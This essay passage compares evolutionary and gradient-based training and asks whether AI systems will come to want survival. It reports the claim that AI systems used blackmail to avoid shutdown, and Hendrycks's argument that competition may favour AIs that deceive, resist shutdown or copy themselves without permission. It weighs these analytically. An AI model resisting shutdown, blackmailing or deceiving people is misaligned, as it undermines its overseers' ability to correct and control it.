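Real networks have many weights, and each mutation changes all of them at once. Suppose the true slopes for two weights are 6 and 2. A mutation of +0.1 to the first weight and −0.1 to the second raises the score by about 0.4. Dividing that by each weight's change gives slope estimates of 4 and −4. A mutation of +0.1 to both raises the score by about 0.8, which gives estimates of 8 and 8. Both pairs of estimates are far from the true slopes, but their averages are 6 and 2.

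Evolution strategies may therefore need a great many mutants, while calculus gives every slope at once. For this reason, many researchers believed that evolution strategies couldn't work on large language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that they used the method to tune every weight in models with billions of weights.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train a model to judge its own knowledge. The training has to compare the model's answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knows the answer, which is awkward for methods that learn from one output at a time. Evolution strategies avoid this problem because they need only a score for the overall behaviour of each mutated copy of the model.

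These models had already learned from human text by gradient descent, so the experiments can't show what mutation would produce from scratch. Evolution strategies also leave out much of natural selection. All the mutants contribute to one successor and the program then discards them, so no mutant founds a lineage of its own.

### When selection amounts to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure that mutates a network by adding a small random number to each weight. If the mutant's loss is no higher than its parent's, the mutant replaces the parent. Otherwise the procedure discards the mutant and mutates the parent again.

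With one weight, half of small mutations increase the loss, and the program rejects them. If we count each rejected mutation as a step of zero, the average step is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, in the direction that reduces the loss. With many weights, the average step has the same length and points in the direction of steepest descent, because movements in every other direction cancel out. The procedure is therefore gradient descent with steps of constant average length, plus random noise.

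A more forgiving rule gives ordinary gradient descent. Suppose the program sometimes accepts a harmful mutation, with probability e^(−βΔL), where ΔL is the increase in loss and β sets how strict the rule is. For small mutations, the average change in the weights is

−(βσ²/2)∇L(w)

which is the gradient descent formula with a step size of βσ²/2.

In a network with a million weights, a typical mutation has a length of about 1,000σ, but the average progress under the strict rule is only 0.4σ, so the noise can far exceed the progress. Whitelam and colleagues therefore compared gradient descent with the average of many separate evolutionary runs. They trained networks with 90 and 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine wave. Averaging 1,000 runs for the small network and 100 for the large one gave nearly the same weights as gradient descent.

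The proof assumes that mutations are very small, the loss depends only on the network's own weights, the network's layout stays fixed, and the runs don't interact. If natural selection met all these conditions, gradient descent would on average produce the same network, and selection itself could hardly explain any mental trait.

But animals exchange genes when they mate, mutations can add new structures, and an animal's success often depends on what its rivals do. The history of life on Earth is also a single run. As the citrate experiment showed, separate runs can have very different outcomes, which are hidden when they are averaged.

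Large mutations can also change which solution does best. Suppose a narrow peak has a score of 10 − 500x², where x is the distance from the top, and a broad peak has a score of 8 − x². Gradient descent can settle at the top of the narrow peak and score 10. But mutants 0.1 away from the narrow top score 5, while mutants the same distance from the broad top score 7.99. A lineage that keeps mutating by this much will do better on the broad peak. Selection can therefore favour networks that still work after mutation, even if another network would score higher unmutated.

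### The Picbreeder comparison

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the site produced mutated offspring for the next choice. Visitors could also publish an image for others to continue from. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returned the pixel's colour. The image therefore shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each neuron's output as an image to see how the network builds up the picture.

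Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took three of these networks, which drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Gradient descent got stuck on a network with the skull's irregular layout, so they rearranged each network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a network with each new layout, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the image. The resulting images looked the same as the originals.

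The neurons inside the two networks behaved differently. In the bred skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons produced irregular patterns that became symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the bred network for an apple, changing one weight only swung the stem. Changing single weights in the gradient-trained skull network distorted the picture.

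Kumar and colleagues call the bred networks' organisation *unified and factored*, because each regularity is represented once and different features can change independently. They call the gradient-trained networks' organisation *fractured and entangled*. They checked that the disorder wasn't just a result of looking at individual neurons by also examining combinations of neurons and changing the weights in random directions. They chose which examples to print, but published the effects of changing every weight.

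They attribute the difference to the order in which the bred networks acquired their features. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors within the first few dozen rounds of breeding, and a face appeared before anything like a skull. Later networks inherited both. Gradient descent fitted its network directly to the finished picture, and that network learned the two sides separately.

This looks like a large effect of the training method, but the comparison changed several other things too:

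- People bred the images without a fixed goal, whereas gradient descent had a target from the start.
- The bred networks started small and grew, whereas the gradient-trained networks had their full size throughout.
- People did the selecting, and people tend to like symmetry.

An earlier experiment, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, helps separate the effect of a fixed target from that of the training method. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder but gave it a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, with nobody choosing images along the way. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target matters more than whether training uses mutation or gradient descent, although a larger network isn't necessarily a disorganised one. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution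 towards a single fixed objective to produce fractured networks too.

Two later papers show that gradient descent can do better. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the bred networks' pattern of connections, randomised the other weights and retrained the networks, which then developed some symmetrical internal features. They also repeatedly removed duplicate neurons from a fully connected network, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical parts. Standard ways of removing the same number of weights didn't have this effect, and the number of layers had to suit the picture.

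Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that they could disturb while another AI model still recognised the picture. This measure is rough, because a weight that hardly affects the picture would also count. Even their best networks were only partly organised, so the results support the claim that good organisation is hard for gradient descent to reach, as well as the claim that it is possible.

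In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found a more direct method. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity, and rewarded the first both for doing its task and for producing activity that was easy to compress. A butterfly network trained this way had much more regular internal patterns. Two of the researchers had worked on the 2025 study, which suggested that better organisation might need an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but they now think a suitable addition to gradient descent may be enough.

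The method also helped a network learn division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers return to 0 after 96. Without the second network, a typical run learned the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve problems it hadn't seen. With it, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps. So better organisation, or at least the pressure towards it, can have practical benefits.

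*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests the hypothesis that an organised network also loses less of what it has learned when it is retrained. It repeatedly retrains the bred skull, butterfly and apple networks, each on variations of its own picture. It includes one variation of the skull that deliberately doesn't fit the network's organisation, to check whether the organisation is what helps.

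Large language models may be fractured in the same way, but this is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, released in 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single method of adding, or enough separate methods to cover both cases. Nobody has evolved a language model from scratch for comparison.

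*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that networks can agree in everything we observe but differ when we intervene. An evolved mind and a trained one could likewise pass the same tests for curiosity or theory of mind, then respond differently to damage or further training. But Picbreeder is weak evidence that natural selection would cause such a difference, because people chose its images and the search had no target, and neither condition is inherent to mutation and selection.

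### What biological evolution adds

Animals evolved under several conditions that ordinary network training lacks. Each of these conditions could explain some mental traits. Self-preservation is a useful test case because almost every animal avoids danger.

The human genome is too small to store a trained brain. It has about 3 billion letters, and each holds two bits because there are four possible letters, for a total of about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so storing even one bit for each would take nearly 17,000 times as much. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. He argued that genes must instead specify rules for wiring the brain, which provide some innate abilities and make others quick to learn.

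The bottleneck could explain why self-preservation takes the form of drives such as fear, since genes have no room for a list of dangers. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits, and engineers can copy them all. It could store cautious responses to many dangers without needing a general fear of them.

But natural selection doesn't always produce a bottleneck, and engineers can impose one on a network. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome is large enough to specify every connection between them. Sheppard and colleagues imposed a similar constraint on a network when they rewarded activity that was easy to compress. A small genome may have encouraged well-organised brains for the same reason, since a rule encoded once in the genome can build both sides of the body.

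Death and reproduction explain more directly why animals usually protect themselves and sometimes don't. An animal that walks off a cliff before it breeds leaves no offspring, so selection removes genes for recklessness. But selection favours survival only as far as it helps genes spread. If an animal could have three young by taking a fatal risk now, but only two by staying safe, selection would favour the risk. Many octopuses, for example, breed once and die.

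Each generation of animals has to learn afresh, as Pope emphasises, and a young animal's mistakes can kill it. This favours caution, the ability to learn fear from a single bad experience, and parents who protect their young. It could also explain play, as in Gwern's example of the kitten. A network, by contrast, can make a fatal mistake in a simulation thousands of times and keep what it learned from each one.

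Competition between members of the same species could explain rivalry, status-seeking and deception. These animals carry slightly different versions of the same genes and need the same food and mates, so one version can spread by helping its bearer outcompete its neighbours. Self-preservation then also includes social behaviour, such as hiding weakness or driving off a rival. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, but both sides used the same network, and losing a game did not remove one version in favour of another.

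None of these conditions is necessary for a learner to avoid danger. The curious *Breakout* agents learned to avoid losing because losing brought back a familiar screen, although no agent died or reproduced. But these conditions might explain why avoiding death is so widespread among animals and so hard to separate from their other motives.

### Whether AI systems will face selection for survival

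In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the technologist Eric Drexler (2025) argues that animals have a drive for self-preservation because of how they evolved, and that AI systems won't have one by default. All of an animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce. Training instead adjusts a network's weights so that it does tasks well, and engineers choose its design and data for the same purpose. Nothing in this process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and which often do worse in the wild as a result.

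He also argues that failed organisms contribute nothing to later generations except by disappearing, whereas every step of gradient descent, even a bad one, provides information about where to go next. This contrast is too sharp, because the mutant that scored −9.61 in the worked example provided as much information about the slope as the better one did. The deaths of less fit organisms are also part of how selection changes a population in nature. The argument about survival is stronger because it depends on what the process rewards rather than how efficiently it learns.

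Drexler lists several ways AI systems could come to act to preserve themselves, including reinforcement learning, designs that give a system lasting goals, economic competition, and the imitation of human text, which contains many examples of people trying to stay alive. He considers these risks easier to deal with than a basic drive to survive, because they depend on choices that people can change.

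In a mailing-list discussion of Drexler's essay, John Clark objected that AI systems had already used blackmail to avoid being turned off. Imitation could explain this, but Clark gave another reason to expect it, which is that a system can't achieve anything it wants once it has been turned off. Drexler had already argued in the essay that this applies only to systems that actually pursue goals, and that a system can reason well about goals without having any of its own.

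Whether a very capable system could avoid having goals is disputed. According to the post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, any system that can carry out long, difficult tasks will tend to behave as if it wants things, however it was made. One commenter objected that people can plan the destruction of the world without wanting it. The reply was that such people still want other things, and that the question is whether anyone could carry out hard plans while wanting nothing. If the post is right, the difference between natural selection and gradient descent matters less than Drexler thinks.

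Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects natural selection to act among AI systems even if no single network evolves during training. He expects companies to use many different systems, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Systems will vary, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread faster than others, so they will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They don't have to reproduce as animals do, because developers can reuse a successful system's design or data, much as rival companies copied features of Google's Chrome browser.

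Hendrycks argues that this will favour selfish systems. A company that tells its AI never to break the law may lose to one that tells its AI not to get caught. Systems would last longer if people found them hard to switch off, perhaps because a power grid or a bank depends on them. Each round of copying could also be very fast, so large changes might take years or less.

Suppose 1% of AI agents resist being switched off, and that this makes them spread 10% faster than the others in each round of copying. After 50 rounds, they would make up about 54% of all agents. If they instead spread 10% more slowly because users disliked them, their share would fall to about 0.005%. Hendrycks's conditions imply that selection will occur, but not whether it will favor agents that resist being switched off.

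His use of "selfish" makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. He applies it to any behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Systems that spread will then tend to be selfish almost by definition. He needs a further argument to show that they will also deceive people or resist being switched off, and he bases it on competition weakening developers' control. This argument is plausible where deception is rewarded and hard to detect, since a system can then spread by merely appearing useful.

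Drexler and Hendrycks disagree less than their titles suggest. Drexler mainly discusses what training does to one system, while Hendrycks discusses which systems people go on to use and copy. Drexler also warns about economic pressure. Breeding domestic animals is itself a form of selection, and it produced docile cattle because farmers decided which animals would breed. Drexler and Hendrycks therefore disagree mostly about whether people will keep that kind of control over AI systems while competing with one another.

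What gets copied also matters. A honeybee worker may die when she stings, but her colony survives and her relatives pass on the genes for stinging. An AI design could likewise spread to millions of computers even if every running copy shuts down without resistance when its task ends. Competition between developers would then favour the survival of the design rather than of any one copy. Selection would favour resisting shutdown much more directly if running systems could copy themselves without permission, because a copy that stayed on would have more time to make others.

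## Hide-and-seek agents and the part played by the environment

The comparison of bred and gradient-trained networks kept the problem fixed and changed the training method. Researchers can also keep gradient descent and change the environment. If a skill then appears in one environment and not in another, the environment must be at least part of its cause.

### Tools that nobody rewarded

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes, in an area with randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move around, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

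Rewards went to whole teams. At each moment, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while each seeker received the opposite. For the first 40% of the game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team received rewards. Agents received a penalty for leaving the play area, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

All the agents used copies of one network, which learned by playing against itself, so the opponents were always about equally good. Six strategies appeared one after another.

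| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

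These figures are approximate. In another measurement, locking the ramps took 132 million games, which OpenAI's computers played in 34 hours.

Once the hiders could build a shelter, seekers that only chased them earned little reward, so training favoured any behaviour that got the seekers inside. The rules and the reward were the same as before, but the hiders' learning had made the seekers' problem harder. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an *autocurriculum*, because each side creates new problems for the other as it learns. The social intelligence hypothesis proposes the same mechanism for animals, but here the training program only adjusted the network's weights, and no agent died or left offspring. Rivals that adapt can therefore drive the growth of skill without natural selection.

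In the fifth strategy, an agent stood on a box, grabbed it and moved with it. This worked because of a quirk in the simulation that let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The researchers had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps. So what the agents learned depended on the details of their environment, including flaws in the simulation.

### Changing the game

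Baker and colleagues tested the environment's influence by varying it while keeping the reward and the training method the same. When they made the starting layouts less random, fewer strategies appeared, and sometimes the hiders just ran away holding boxes as shields. Agents also learned to use tools in some other games. But the training settings mattered too, since the agents never reached the stage of locking ramps when each update of the weights used too few examples.

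The researchers also replaced the game with an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted toward unfamiliarity, but they moved the boxes much less when details such as rotation and speed also counted.

A simple calculation suggests why. If a box can be in 100 places, the agent has 100 situations to discover by pushing it. If the box can also face in 12 directions, there are 1,200 situations, and with three such boxes there are about 1.7 billion. Almost anything the agent does then leads to a new situation, so it gains little by doing anything elaborate. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting when agents received the full details, but in hide-and-seek nobody had to decide which details were interesting.

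This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opponents, because the reward changed along with the game. Movement is also a crude measure of skill, since an agent that pushes boxes around aimlessly can move them further than one that builds a shelter. The result is still reasonable evidence that rivals can direct learning towards useful parts of a complicated world better than simple novelty rewards do.

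### What the agents did not learn

Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of object. They did slightly better than both agents with no earlier training and agents trained to seek novelty at three tasks: returning to a starting place, locking boxes in a hidden order, and putting boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at keeping track of how many boxes had gone behind each wall. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder more slowly than agents with no earlier training, although they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the skills were too entangled with the original game to be reused.

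The hiders did cooperate. During the preparation time, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. But teammates always received the same reward, so an agent didn't need loyalty to help a teammate. Agents could send messages only through their movements, and the study doesn't show whether they understood what their opponents knew. A hider that locks a ramp may have learned only that locking ramps leads to more reward.

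The researchers gave the agents the position and speed of each visible object separately, and designed the network to process objects one by one. The agents therefore did not have to discover that the world consists of objects, as Minsky expected every intelligence to do.

More recent work on competition often starts with a language model. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained language models to play simple games, including a small version of poker, against continually improving copies of themselves. The models' scores on mathematics tests rose, although the games contained no mathematics problems. This looks like better transfer than the hide-and-seek agents showed, but the models had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning. The games may have taught them to use methods they had learned from people, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what competition alone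 can produce.

### Good decisions require a causal model

Experiments like these show what particular agents learned in particular environments. A theorem can cover every agent that does a task well enough, whether natural selection or gradient descent produced it.

One such theorem concerns *causal models*, which specify what would happen if somebody changed something. Without one, an animal might know that umbrellas and wet streets go together but couldn't tell whether handing out umbrellas would make the streets wet. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps making good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its surroundings.

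The proof works out the model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor has to guess, without an examination, whether a patient has a fever. A certain drug leaves 20% of those who take it with a fever. We don't know that figure, but the doctor behaves as well as someone who does. Imagine a ward where a proportion q of the patients have taken the drug and somebody has deliberately given all the others a fever. The chance that a patient has a fever is

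0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

The best guess is "fever" if q is below 62.5% and "no fever" if it is above. If we describe one ward after another and see the doctor's guess switch at 62.5%, we can calculate the 20%. Similar questions about patients who haven't taken the drug would show whether the drug makes any difference. The full proof does this for every variable that affects how well the decision turns out.

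The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment, although it may know which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the decision must not alter the parts of the environment that determine its success. This last condition fits diagnosis better than hunting, but Richens and Everitt expect they could remove it. The theorem can fail in rare, finely balanced environments. An agent whose decisions are slightly worse than the best still has an approximate model, which may lack the weaker causal links.

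### Long plans require a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. A *world model* here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of situations, that these probabilities never change, and that the agent can see which situation it is in and can get from any situation to any other.

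The agent must be able to pursue many different goals, each with up to n steps. It needn't be very good at them, but if the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability p, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)p.

Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when the agent pushes it. We let the agent choose between two goals for its next ten pushes, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. Each goal requires a different first move, so we can see which one the agent chooses. If r is 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success. If r is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. An agent that always chooses the better goal therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r goes from 2 to 3, and from this we can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. With 100 pushes, the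 same method narrows the range to 29.6% to 30.6%.

For an agent that makes mistakes, the error in an estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps has a model accurate to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent reaches the same accuracy if it can handle goals of 201 steps. So an agent that can handle long plans must have an accurate model even if it often fails, though it may still know little about very rare events.

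The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action. Such an agent could know which of two doors is more likely to open without knowing how likely either is to open. The theorem is also limited to agents that can see the whole situation, which no animal can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents with only a partial view.

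Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 situations and five possible actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average.

They suggest that their theorem could "explain away" theories that attribute abilities such as planning and imagination to social complexity. A solitary animal that had to find its way to many different goals, and might die if it failed, would need a world model too. The octopus makes this plausible. But the theorem doesn't show how many animals have needed to pursue so wide a range of goals, and a solitary animal's model would contain other minds only if they affected its goals. The argument therefore weakens the claim that planning requires companions more than it weakens the claim that theory of mind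 requires them.

A world model also doesn't determine what an agent wants. In the theorem, the agent pursues whichever goal it is given. The same knowledge of the door would help an agent that wanted to escape and one that wanted to keep others in. So even if every capable planner needs a world model, we can't infer that it will be curious, want to survive or care about anyone.

The theorem also doesn't specify what happens inside the agent. The method uses only the agent's behaviour, so an enormous table listing the right action for every goal would count as containing a world model. The two Picbreeder skull networks produced the same picture with very different internal organisation, and two planners could differ in the same way, so researchers would have to look inside capable minds to find out whether they organise their knowledge alike.

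### Whether networks represent the world alike

A network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which pictures or sentences have similar lists within each one. They can't compare the lists directly across networks, because the tenth number in one network doesn't correspond to the tenth in another.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared vision networks with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in a vision network, then counted how many of those neighbours' captions were also nearest neighbours of the picture's own caption in a language model. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, so two lists of ten that share three score 0.3.

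Language models that predicted text better had internal representations more similar to those of vision networks, although most of the vision networks were trained without text. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks also had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who compared our perceptions to shadows on the wall of a cave.

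Huh and colleagues propose that three pressures make networks converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. The third resembles Minsky's sparseness principle, applied to gradient descent. Because the argument depends on having many tasks, they don't expect narrow systems to converge. The Picbreeder networks are therefore a weak counterexample, since each only had to draw one picture.

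They also show mathematically how training on pictures and training on words could lead to the same result. Suppose ravens appear in 1% of scenes and snow in 10%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1% of scenes. If they appear together in 0.5%, that is five times as often as chance predicts. Some training methods make a network treat two things as more similar when this ratio is higher. If every scene had exactly one description and every description fitted only one scene, a network trained on descriptions would find the same ratios as one trained on pictures.

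Real descriptions leave things out, since a caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave better agreement, as their account predicts, but the highest score between language and vision was 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is far above chance, since two random lists of ten neighbours among 1,024 items would score about 0.01, but most of the neighbours still differed between the networks.

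### Neighbours and distances

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that on many measures, networks that use longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers to compare, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so larger networks have more chances to match by luck.

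To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. They then counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced.

The table shows how closely each measure of agreement with vision networks followed the language models' ability, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
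|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall geometry (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better models were still more alike in which things they placed near each other, but there was little evidence that they were more alike in the distances between those things. Two networks might both place ravens next to crows but differ in how much closer ravens are to crows than to pigeons. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim, that models converge on which things are neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

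The agreement may extend beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks converge in structure more than in geometry. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the evidence comes from joining all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links. Larger models shared more of these links, but the trend was weaker when the links also had to be similar in length.

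*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) suggests that the agreement between vision and language is coarse. When the researchers increased the number of items from 1,024 to millions, agreement fell if they kept looking at the same small number of neighbours, but stayed stable if they looked at the nearest 1% of all items. A raven's nearest neighbours among a thousand pictures may be any birds, but among millions they may be ravens in the same pose and light, which captions rarely mention. The study also found that the trend towards better agreement levels off among stronger language models.

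Together, these results support the idea that capable networks sort things into similar broad groups, but not that all networks are approaching one detailed picture of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have a common structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because reality isn't itself a representation and so can't be what representations converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity can't establish what a representation is about. A pattern of activity that occurs in response to ravens, and also to crows in poor light, could represent ravens or large black birds. To find out which, researchers would have to study how the network uses the pattern in a task.

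### The world or human data

Even real agreement between networks could come from the world itself, since ravens and crows look alike to any observer, or from human choices. People choose what to photograph and which features to mention in a caption, and both networks could have learned from those choices.

Human language increases the agreement. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a family of vision networks that learned from pictures with captions, matched language models better than other vision networks did. The match weakened after further training on sorting pictures into categories. But networks that learned from pictures alone also showed some agreement, so captions can't explain all of it.

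Colour shows how hard it is to separate the two sources. Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on text arrange colours in much the same way as human perception does, and that a simple analysis of which colours appear together in photographs gives a similar arrangement. Both results depend partly on human vision, because people wrote the text and engineers designed the cameras to suit our eyes. The results are therefore not fully independent evidence of a fact about the world. Many birds have four types of colour receptor instead of our three, so a network trained on what they see might arrange colours differently.

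Neural networks can also be compared with brains, which evolution and individual learning shaped without gradient descent on a computer. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks' representations partly resemble those in the brain, and suggest that this is because both solve similar problems with similar data. The resemblance might also be partly deliberate, since AI researchers often try to imitate human abilities and may neglect designs that work differently.

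*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) tested how training data affects a vision network's similarity to the human brain. The researchers trained versions of one network, DINOv3, from scratch on ordinary photographs, satellite images or biological images, without labels or text. They then compared the networks' activity with that of human brains looking at the same pictures. The largest networks, trained on the largest number of ordinary photographs, were the most similar to the brain. The networks resembled the early visual areas first, and needed much more training to resemble areas such as the prefrontal cortex.

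This is the best evidence here that a network can become more like a human brain without learning from human language. It also suggests that what networks converge on depends on which part of the world they see. Satellite images show the same planet as ordinary photographs, but from a viewpoint humans didn't evolve with. An alien on another planet, or even an octopus on the seafloor, might therefore group things quite differently from us while representing its own surroundings just as well.

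Ordinary photographs still reflect what people find worth photographing. Researchers could reduce that influence by training networks on continuous footage from cameras attached to wild animals. They could also study networks that learn to predict the results of their own actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly tested these for convergence. If such networks came to group things as ours do without any human pictures or text, the world would explain the similarity much better than human data would.
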